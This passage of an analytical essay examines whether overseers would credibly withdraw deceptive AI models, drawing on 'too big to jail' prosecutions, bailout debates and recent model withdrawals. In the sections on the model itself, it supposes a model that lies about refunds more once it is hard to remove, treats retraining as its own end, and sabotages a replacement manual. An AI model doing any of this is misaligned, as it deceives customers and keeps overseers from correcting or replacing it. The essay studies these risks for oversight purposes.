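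Andersen's collapse also left one fewer firm to replace the next one prosecuted. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four remaining firms, admitted to fraud over tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million without a conviction. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, defence lawyers by then routinely cited Andersen as a reason not to charge companies at all. But Andersen was already losing clients and facing lawsuits over Enron, so it might have collapsed even without the prosecution.

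### Deferred prosecution

KPMG's settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement. As *DPA DOA* (2015) explains, prosecutors file charges but agree to suspend the case while the defendant serves a kind of probation. If the defendant keeps to the terms, prosecutors drop the charges. They first used such agreements for individuals and extended them to organisations in the early 1990s. A company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and improves its internal controls, sometimes under an independent monitor. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, except that prosecutors file no charges.

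Both became common after Andersen. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, report 101 agreements in 2015, about ten times as many as in 2005. Corporate convictions fell to 99 in 2018, the lowest on record.

If a company breaks a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the charges, but they would face the same possible loss of licences, contracts and jobs that made them hold back the first time. The company therefore has little more reason to expect a conviction than before, unless it has become easier to replace or the breach has made the public much angrier.

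### HSBC

From 2006 to 2010 HSBC's American bank monitored its Mexican business so poorly that drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through it. Other parts of the group disguised payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions. In December 2012 HSBC admitted this, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

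The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) describes how the government reached this decision. Republican staff wrote it from internal Treasury emails, and the committee never formally adopted it. In September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. British regulators warned that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster". George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve about the danger of contagion. In November the attorney general, Eric Holder, attended a meeting at which the department offered HSBC a deferred prosecution.

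A guilty plea would not have closed the bank by itself. The Comptroller could have decided not to hold a hearing on the bank's charter, or held one and left the charter in place. The British regulators feared that depositors and other banks would not wait for that decision. Nobody seems to have had a good estimate of the danger. When prosecutors asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, it said it could not offer any meaningful assessment.

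Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might harm the national or even the world economy. In May he said that people had misconstrued this, and that "banks are not too big to jail". The staff report concludes that fear for the financial system decided the matter. Holder's political opponents wrote the report, and they had to rely on what Treasury officials wrote about the Justice Department because the department gave the committee none of its own records. But Holder's testimony in March supports the report's conclusion.

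### Pfizer

In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion for promoting medicines for unapproved uses. The criminal part of the case concerned Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug that Pfizer had promoted for uses the regulator had refused to approve because of safety concerns. The criminal fine was $1.195 billion, the largest that any American court had imposed at the time, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*.

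American law excludes companies convicted of health-care fraud from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes that pay for much of the country's medicine. Exclusion would have cost Pfizer a large part of its sales, and patients might have lost drugs that no other company made. Instead a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, Inc., pleaded guilty, and Pfizer kept its access to the programmes, according to Drug Discovery News' *U.S. DOJ hits Pfizer with $2.3 billion fine*. The same subsidiary had already agreed to plead guilty in an earlier case, according to Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ*, so a second conviction probably did the group little further harm.

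The fine hurt Pfizer's shareholders without interrupting anyone's treatment. It is less clear whether the fine was enough to restrain the company. Michael Loucks, the acting US attorney whose office led the Bextra investigation, said Pfizer had been breaking the same laws while it was in his office settling an earlier case against another subsidiary, Warner-Lambert.

In both cases the law still allowed the severe sanction, but prosecutors applied a milder one. Milder sanctions did not always include a large fine, since Garrett (2016) found in *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* that almost half of the deferred and non-prosecution agreements that companies signed from 2001 to 2012 included no criminal fine.

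### How often a conviction destroys a company

It would be reasonable to avoid convictions if they regularly destroyed companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used Garrett's database of convicted organisations to check whether they do. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures for the 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010.

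| What became of the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business and listed on the same exchange | 36 |
| Merged or taken over on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed for reasons other than the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |

Andersen is missing from the table because it was a partnership with no traded shares. A more serious problem is that prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they offered agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the 51 convicted companies were those best able to survive a conviction. The sample is also small. Even if one conviction in twenty destroyed the company, there would be a 7% chance that all 51 survived. A one-in-twenty risk of destroying a bank like HSBC is not negligible.

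Later cases showed that prosecutors could convict a very large bank without causing the disaster that British officials had feared in 2012. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas were convicted in 2014 after pleading guilty, and BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in all. In 2015 five more big banks agreed to plead guilty to manipulating currency markets. No panic followed. But regulators chose to let all seven banks keep their American licences, so we cannot judge from these cases how much damage a revocation would have done.

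Officials who overestimate the cost of a sanction weaken the threat as much as if the cost were real, because the party they want to deter responds to what it expects them to do. In the earlier worked example, the chance that the overseer acted was 1 − C/5, where C was the cost of withdrawal in billions of dollars. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost $1 billion, but officials believe it would cost $4 billion. A developer that knows what they believe puts the chance of withdrawal at 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the largest gain the threat can deter falls from $40 million to $10 million.

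Such a mistake can last a long time, because officials who never impose the sanction never find out that it would have done less damage than they thought, and the companies they supervise have good reason not to correct them. Markoff proposes that prosecutors ask in each case whether a conviction would threaten the company's core business, and keep deferred prosecution for the few cases where it would. For a bank, that depends on whether it would actually lose its charter, which prosecutors can ask the regulator before they decide.

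*Does Conviction Matter?* (Alexander and Arlen, 2018) defends the agreements on different grounds. Alexander and Arlen argue that agencies may be better able to protect themselves when prosecutors don't insist on a guilty plea, because many agencies can then exclude a company when, and only when, exclusion is appropriate. Shirley also cites them for the view that a company's misconduct damages its reputation whatever form the settlement takes. If that is right, replacing a conviction with an agreement may weaken deterrence less than Markoff supposes.

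### Companies that offended again

Garrett lists nine financial groups that settled more than one criminal case with federal prosecutors between 2001 and 2015, including HSBC, Barclays and JPMorgan. The Swiss bank UBS made agreements in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013. In 2015 prosecutors declared that UBS had broken the 2012 agreement. This time they insisted on a guilty plea, but the fine for the breach was $203 million, far less than the other banks agreed to pay for manipulating currencies. A bank watching this would not have concluded that breaking an agreement was especially dangerous.

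HSBC was treated leniently more than once, but its later agreements with prosecutors don't show that leniency caused further misconduct. Several years into the 2012 agreement, its monitor reported that its controls were still far from adequate and that some staff had resisted the reforms. The agreement nevertheless expired without a prosecution, and HSBC signed two more, over currency trading in 2018 and over American clients' tax evasion in 2019. Lund and Sarin take the later agreements as a sign that the first did not deter HSBC. But the currency trades dated from 2010 and 2011, and the tax evasion from 2000 to 2010, so HSBC committed both offences before it signed the 2012 agreement.

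*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours tougher enforcement, identified 38 companies against which the Justice Department brought a new criminal case after an earlier agreement. The department made at least one further agreement with 24 of them. This record gives companies good reason to doubt the threat of prosecution, but some of the new cases may have concerned offences that predated the earlier agreement.

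Lund and Sarin examined 272 publicly traded companies that prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, and found that 51 of them (18.7%) had faced more than one case. The repeat offenders' fines averaged 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for companies with a single case. A few tiny companies with heavy fines could account for much of that gap. Repeat offenders were also far larger, and a large company has more employees who might break the law. If a company has ten divisions, each with a 5% chance of committing a crime in a given period, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, even if its managers are no more reckless than anyone else's. But Lund and Sarin also found that the same companies paid less, relative to their size, for later offences than for their first, which size alone does not explain.

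Shirley's study comes closest to testing whether leniency leads to more misconduct. It compares companies that signed agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, before and after settlements reached from 2003 to 2018. Companies with agreements were less likely to face another prosecution, or action over their accounts by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. But they were more likely than convicted companies to violate other regulations. Fewer prosecutions might mean that the companies had reformed, or that prosecutors were reluctant to charge them again. Shirley also cites research by Gallo and colleagues in which companies committed fewer violations while a monitor was watching and more once the monitor had left. This suggests that supervision restrained them more than the threat of reviving the charges did, although that threat also ended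 when the agreement did.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, although airlines had hundreds of them in service and could not quickly replace them. The danger was by then so obvious that regulators accepted the very high cost of withdrawing the aircraft, but punishing the company proved harder.

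In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because employees had misled the aviation regulator about the 737 Max's flight-control software, but they deferred the prosecution. FlightGlobal lists the terms as a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of crash victims. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper fraud-prevention programme.

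At first, prosecutors seemed ready to carry out the threat they had held in reserve for three years. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but in December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal because of its terms for monitoring the company. By May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department had dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement failed "to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no power to refuse. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and declined to rehear them in May.

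A conviction could have endangered Boeing's contracts with the Pentagon and NASA, although The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case* notes that the agencies could have waived any restrictions. The government gave a different reason for settling: it might lose at trial. O'Connor found this unconvincing, since Boeing had already confessed. Nobody outside the department can say how much the contracts mattered. But a company deciding whether to honour such an agreement can see that Boeing broke one and still avoided a conviction, and that its criminal fine was $243.6 million both times.

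## Moral hazard when nobody expects a model to be withdrawn

Moral hazard requires somebody who gains by being careless, expects to escape the penalty, and behaves differently as a result. Directors at HSBC and Boeing could read a court filing and work out what prosecutors would probably do next. It is less clear who would make a similar prediction about the withdrawal of an AI model. In the case of the deceptive model, it could be the developer, the bank that uses the model, the bank's competitors, or the model itself.

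### The developer

Careful testing costs money and delays a release. A developer that expects its customers to keep using a deceptive model can test less, release sooner and leave known faults for a later version.

The developer also has a reason to make its model harder to remove. In the two-step game, it could gain $2 million by skipping the tests only because withdrawal would cost the bank $10 million instead of $1 million, so it would pay up to $2 million to raise the bank's cost that far. It could offer a discount to a bank that sends all its conversations through the model, or build tools that work with no other model. Many companies do these things just to keep their customers, so a discount doesn't prove that a developer is trying to escape sanctions.

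Besides withdrawal, developers have to fear lawsuits from customers and competition from other suppliers, since a bank choosing its first model can pick the supplier with the best record. But competition is strongest before the bank has built anything around the model. A developer that counts on its customers' dependence will therefore spend less on tests for faults that take a long time to notice, such as occasional lies about fees, while still testing for faults that a bank would notice during a trial.

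### The business customer

The bank was the overseer in the game, but a regulator may also need to restrain the bank. The bank can save money by not keeping a fallback, meaning a substitute it has arranged and tested in advance. Suppose a fallback costs $1.5 million a year and would cut the cost of a withdrawal from $10 million to $0.5 million. The fallback is worth having if the chance that the regulator orders a withdrawal is at least 16% a year.

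That chance depends on what the other banks have done, because the regulator considers the damage to all of them. If most have a fallback, the order would do little harm, and each bank might put the chance at 30%. A fallback then saves it an average of $2.85 million a year, so it keeps one. If few banks have one, the regulator will hesitate. At a 5% chance, a fallback saves less than $0.5 million a year, so no bank wants to pay for one. Either situation can sustain itself, much as in Farhi and Tirole's model of banks that all borrow short-term. No bank has to plan this, since its own fallback would not change the regulator's decision. Outages give banks a separate reason to prepare, but only for a few hours without the model.

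A bank may also lack a fallback because nobody there thought about withdrawal. This is an oversight rather than moral hazard. A warning might correct it, but would not change the plans of a bank that has worked out that the regulator will back down.

### Competitors that choose the same model

Suppose nine of a country's ten banks use model A, and the tenth is choosing between A and model B. Each model has a 10% chance a year of turning out to be deceptive. If B did, the regulator would make the one bank using it give it up, which would cost that bank $10 million. The regulator would not make nine or ten banks give up A, so if A turned out to be deceptive, each bank would keep it and pay $3 million to handle complaints and compensate customers. The risk costs the tenth bank an average of $1 million a year with B and $0.3 million with A. It will choose A unless B's other advantages are worth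 more than $0.7 million a year.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model of bank failures, a bank that invested differently from its rivals could profit when they failed. Similarly, a tenth bank using B could win customers while its nine competitors struggled without A. But it would gain this advantage only if the regulator withdrew A, so if nobody expects a withdrawal, the tenth bank has nothing to gain by choosing B.

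Banks also have ordinary reasons to use the same model. It may be the best, new employees may already know how to work with it, and a manager who buys what everyone else buys is less likely to be blamed if it goes wrong. So a regulator cannot conclude from nine banks using one model alone that they are counting on the regulator to be lenient.

### The model itself

A model can be subject to moral hazard only if it meets three conditions. It must have aims that extend beyond the current conversation or task, because the overseer would withdraw it later. It must expect its behaviour to affect whether the overseer sanctions it. And it must be able to judge the overseer's costs well enough to tell which threats the overseer would carry out. The last condition may be the easiest to meet, because a model that answers customers' questions and drafts emergency plans for a bank has much of the information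 that the managers would use to estimate the cost of removing it.

Suppose the bank's model meets all three conditions and aims to keep refunds low. While the bank can still replace it easily, the model has a reason to lie rarely and only where auditors are unlikely to look. Once the staff have gone, it can lie more often, because it expects the bank to tolerate the lies.

But such a model has more to lose from retraining than its developer does. Retraining costs the developer some money, but for the model, successful retraining would be as bad as withdrawal, because nothing would pursue its aim afterwards. The threat to retrain should outlast the threat to withdraw, so the model could risk being careless only if it also expected the overseer to miss the flaw, or expected retraining to leave the aim intact.

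Most of the argument holds even if the model has no aims. Suppose it is indifferent to being withdrawn and denies refunds only because training gave higher scores to conversations that ended without one. It lies to the same share of customers in its first month, when withdrawal would cost the bank $1 million, as in its fifth year, when withdrawal would cost $10 million. The threat of withdrawal never restrained this model, so the model behaves the same when the threat is no longer credible. Customers are still worse off, because the developer skips the tests and the bank keeps the model.

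A model also has to be indifferent to the consequences of its withdrawal. A model that places no value on its own survival but wants refunds to stay low still has a reason to avoid withdrawal, unless it expects its successor to keep them low too.

Researchers could look for such reasoning by giving a model the same tasks under two descriptions, one saying that a replacement is ready and the other that nobody could take over its work. If the model deceived people more often under the second description, that would be weak evidence that it was considering how hard it would be for the overseer to withdraw it, because it might only be acting out the kind of story the description suggested.

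### Dependence that a model seeks

In a second thought experiment, two models do the bank's work equally well. One does so because its developer trained it to be helpful. The other does so to make itself harder to remove, because it predicts that the bank will dismiss the people whose work it takes over. For the first year, the bank could not tell the two apart. It would cut the same jobs with either model, and the cost of withdrawal would rise by the same amount.

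The two models behave differently when the bank asks for something that would make the model easier to replace, such as a manual for teaching new staff the work or help connecting another supplier's model. The first model does this as well as it does everything else, while the second leaves gaps in the manual or reports that the connection is unreliable when it works well.

Only the second model seeks dependence. The bank comes to depend on the first without anyone wanting that, since the bank was trying to save on wages and the model was answering questions. Dependence can also grow through selection. Developers tend to keep the features that bring customers back, and some of these may also make customers dependent, even if neither the developer nor the model intended it. This may partly explain why users defended GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it.

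How the bank came to depend on its model affects how likely the flaw is to be serious, though not the cost of withdrawing the model. If the model has sabotaged the manual, its deception plainly goes beyond fees, and the case for withdrawing it is stronger. The origin of the dependence also affects how the bank should prepare. The bank can let a merely useful model help train its own replacements, but if the model might be seeking dependence, people need to check the fallback without its help.

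### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

When the state closes a bank, the owners lose money, and in Suarez's model the prospect of that loss makes them careful. An AI model owns nothing, so financial penalties can restrain only the developer and the customers. The AI model also loses nothing by being withdrawn, unless it has aims like those described above.

A bank rescue also costs public money, and officials have to explain where it went, as they did after Continental Illinois. Leaving a deceptive model in place requires no public money and perhaps no decision. The loss falls on customers who believe no refund exists and do not know they have lost anything. Tolerating the model is therefore politically easier than rescuing a bank, and harder to detect afterwards. A closer parallel is a regulator that leaves a weak bank open without giving it money, the case Mailath and Mester studied.

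Developers can copy models and release successors, while nobody could rebuild a closed bank within days. Withdrawing one version of a model is therefore less disruptive than closing a bank, but also less permanent.

A bank's creditors can charge it more for taking risks, but a model has no creditors. Its developer's lenders and shareholders may lose no money when the model deceives people, unless customers leave. If customers cannot leave, these investors have less reason to ask how the model behaves.

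An overseer of AI models has an easier job than a bank regulator in one respect, because it can investigate a model openly without causing a run. A rumour of closure can start a run that destroys a bank, as British regulators feared in the case of HSBC. Some of the model's customers may move to other suppliers during the investigation, which makes the model less disruptive to withdraw if the overseer finds something serious.

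### Charity hazard

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes a moral hazard that can arise even if the government never rescues a company's shareholders. In what Trout calls charity hazard, a company takes less care because the prospect of government help limits how much it can lose. Governments cannot credibly promise to abandon a critical industry or leave disaster victims without relief, and they often charge nothing for this protection. When they do charge, they struggle to match the price to the risk. The American programme that backs terrorism insurance charges roughly flat rates, and only after a loss. Trout cites evidence that it has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other countries.

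Suppose extra testing would cost a developer $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would pay for the testing. If the government would pay 60% of the accident's cost by containing the damage and compensating victims, the testing would save the developer an average of only $40 million a year, and the developer would not do the extra testing.

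Trout asks whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is too big to fail in this sense, and gives two conditions. First, an accident must be serious enough to force the government into an emergency response. Trout considers this condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, such as criminals using AI to make weapons or AI agents causing infrastructure to fail. Second, the government must see the industry as important enough to the economy or national security to prop up after such an accident. Trout thinks this is becoming more likely, since American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI that way.

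Besides saving a bankrupt company, the government might help by providing emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans or generous contracts. It is uncertain how much of this help a company can expect when it is clearly to blame. Trout briefly examines the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and concludes that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services and funds.

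An accident could also turn the government against the industry. Trout points out that anyone who expects a regulatory backlash should expect less charity hazard, because a backlash and a bailout are to some extent mutually exclusive. A developer that expects a backlash has more reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $1 billion if the government bailed it out and $20 billion if the government cracked down. The $50 million of testing is worthwhile if the developer expects to lose at least $5 billion on average from an accident, so it would skip the tests only if it thought a bailout was more than about 80% likely.

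A government can rescue an industry and still crack down on it. The United States rescued its banks in 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act two years later. Trout argues, by comparison with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, that a backlash may also fall on the whole industry. Suppose a crackdown would cost AI developers $20 billion in total, of which the careless developer would bear $4 billion. Testing would then save that developer an average of only $40 million a year, so it would skip the tests even if it were sure that a crackdown would follow an accident.

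### Rescuing a company and tolerating its model

The recent debate about whether AI is too big to fail has mostly been about money, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether overseers would withdraw a model. A government could rescue a developer and still withdraw its main model, or let the developer go bankrupt while a buyer kept that model running, even if it was deceptive.

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's investment in data centres. She said federal loan guarantees would make borrowing much cheaper, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reports that she soon said the word had "muddied the point". The chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that OpenAI had or wanted guarantees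 for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). A day later, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials who said the idea was not under consideration.

In a letter to the White House, published on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that OpenAI had asked for tax credits and loan guarantees. She suspected it might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that a bailout was the main aim. He argues that OpenAI gains from merely seeming too big to fail, because politicians hesitate to withdraw their support and investors are more willing to sign deals. If he is right, a developer could benefit for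 years from the expectation of a rescue, even if no rescue ever happens.

Several writers think a rescue is unlikely. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that technology companies are unlike banks because talented employees of a failed company go to work elsewhere. He also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who said the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, but OpenAI employs few people and a crash would itself cast doubt on AI's strategic value. He also thinks a bailout would be very unpopular and other companies could use the data centres. Zitron, in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, compares $178.5 billion of American data-centre credit deals in 2025 with nearly $9 trillion of outstanding mortgages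 in mid-2008. He expects a collapse would hurt share prices without causing a financial crisis.

Others are more worried about the scale of the investment. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, reports that the largest technology companies had by then committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending. Not all of these commitments are debts, so the figure does not refute Zitron's comparison. Brian Judge (2026), in *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心*, a Chinese-language column calling for financial stability to be central to the Federal Reserve's work on AI, expects the pressure for a rescue to come from lenders. If short-term credit dried up, he argues, the Federal Reserve would face enormous pressure to guarantee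 data-centre debt and support lenders that are not banks. He also points out that chips account for about half the cost of a data centre and are largely unusable after three to five years. Another company could still take over a data centre soon after a crash, but the longer the lenders waited, the less they would recover.

Schiff (November 2026) warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* that investors might be counting on a repeat of the 2008 bailouts, and urged Congress to rule it out. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Politicians in office after a crash can break such promises, which is the weakness Kydland and Prescott described. Help can also come without a crash, and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill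 Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bill then before Congress was already full of giveaways to the industry.

Most of the reasons for expecting no rescue tell us little about whether an overseer would withdraw a model.

| Reason to expect no rescue | Does it make withdrawal more credible? |
|---|---|
| Other developers would replace one that failed (Sacks) | Yes, if their models lack the flaw and customers can switch in time |
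| A bailout would be unpopular (Leicht) | Hardly, since leaving a model in place needs no vote and attracts little attention |
| OpenAI employs few people (Leicht) | No, because withdrawal disrupts the work of its customers, who employ far more |
| AI borrowing is small beside the mortgage market of 2008 (Zitron) | Slightly, since the financial damage would be smaller, but customers would lose the same work |

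One can therefore consistently believe that no AI company will ever get a bailout and that overseers will still tolerate deceptive models. The two questions are connected, though, because investors' losses can make officials reluctant to impose a sanction. If a regulator withdrew a large developer's main model, share prices might fall sharply. A government that takes pride in a rising stock market may treat that fall as a measure of what society would lose, although it is a poor one.

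Events at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, suggest how such pressure might work. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down on 12 November 2026 amid controversy over his personal relationships. Schiff writes that the sector lost $500 billion in value in the scandal's first six days. The board at first declined to take Huang back, but reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership for the sake of the company and the American economy (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reported that critics saw the reinstatement as the first government bailout of the AI industry.

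The president used the economy as an argument for reversing a penalty, and the board reversed it, although the case involved neither a government rescue of a bankrupt company nor a decision about withdrawing a model. The board gave its own reasons, including the interests of shareholders and employees. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, reports that the board also relied on assurances from senior officials that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Trump and Huang have a close personal relationship, so a developer without one has less reason to expect the same help.

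## What happened when deployed models were pulled or ordered out

Governments, customers and developers have already removed several AI models from use. If the cost of withdrawing a model rises as people build more around it, the models people have built most around should take longer to remove, and overseers should be more likely to give up or change their minds. Most of the removals did not punish a model's misbehaviour, so they are better evidence about the cost of withdrawal than about whether the threat of it deters misbehaviour.

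### Fable 5, three days after launch

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

On Friday afternoon the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. O'Brien and colleagues put restrictions on particular users at the mild end of their list, but this one led to a complete withdrawal.

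The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government's testing scheme was voluntary, so no rule required Anthropic to agree. The order was therefore more a precaution than a penalty.

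In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness of this kind should not lead to the recall of a model offered to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several older and weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

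The withdrawal probably did little harm to most customers. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Opus 4.8, Anthropic's latest model for general use until that week, stayed available. Three days was also too short for customers to cut staff or lose the skills to do the work themselves. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software lost more, because no other model on the market was as good at it.

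By Sunday, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had written to the government asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people defending computer networks. The speed of the letter suggests that customers will campaign against a withdrawal even when they have only just begun to use a model, if they expect a lot from it.

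The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in the commerce secretary's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on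 procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. If it didn't, or if circumstances changed, the government could reimpose the controls.

The order may have made the next threat easier to believe. Anthropic had refused to hold back its release when officials asked. When they asked OpenAI later that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, it did so and delayed the full launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think the process was optimal. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but Kreps and Wilson would expect a developer to behave this way after seeing the government accept the drawbacks of acting against a rival. Developers learned only that the government will pull a model in its first week, when hardly anything depends on it.

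### Claude at the Pentagon

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was far more deeply embedded when the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon imposed this sanction because of a contract dispute, not because the model had misbehaved. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

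Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified networks. Its role there was limited, however. A former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. It summarised intelligence and had no connection to weapons. Contractors had built more around it. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that the software company Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool to write prompts and workflows for Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets, and would have to rebuild parts of it.

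One official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that Anthropic would be punished for forcing the Pentagon to do it. In the notation used earlier, this official accepted a large C for the sake of R. A federal judge in San Francisco later concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

The Pentagon's dependence was also one of its reasons for acting. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, took it as a warning. In a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he had imagined the software refusing to work in the middle of the next operation. He said the Pentagon's leaders were startled by how much they might depend on one supplier,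 with no alternative.

This is a serious problem for the argument's fourth premise, that the benefit of withdrawal rises more slowly than its cost. Michael feared a refusal at a critical moment, and each new operation that relied on Claude would have made such a refusal more harmful. As the Pentagon saw it, embedding Claude in more operations increased H as well as C. The same reasoning applies to any flaw that could make a model stop working, or work against its users, when they need it most.

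On 27 February President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a six-month period for switching to another supplier (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). A memo dated 6 March, obtained by CBS News, gave commanders 180 days to remove the products (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) calculated that the two memos moved the deadline from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September.

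The March memo also let units apply to keep Claude for critical work if "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The exemption makes the order easier to carry out, but it also means that the units that have prepared least can expect the most lenient treatment.

Many users did not want to give Claude up. Air Force Times describes staff who delayed replacing it because they were still building workflows with it, and developers who would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some people went back to searching the data by hand in Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. If enough officials had done the same, few substitutes would have been ready in time,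 and the government would have had a stronger reason to settle.

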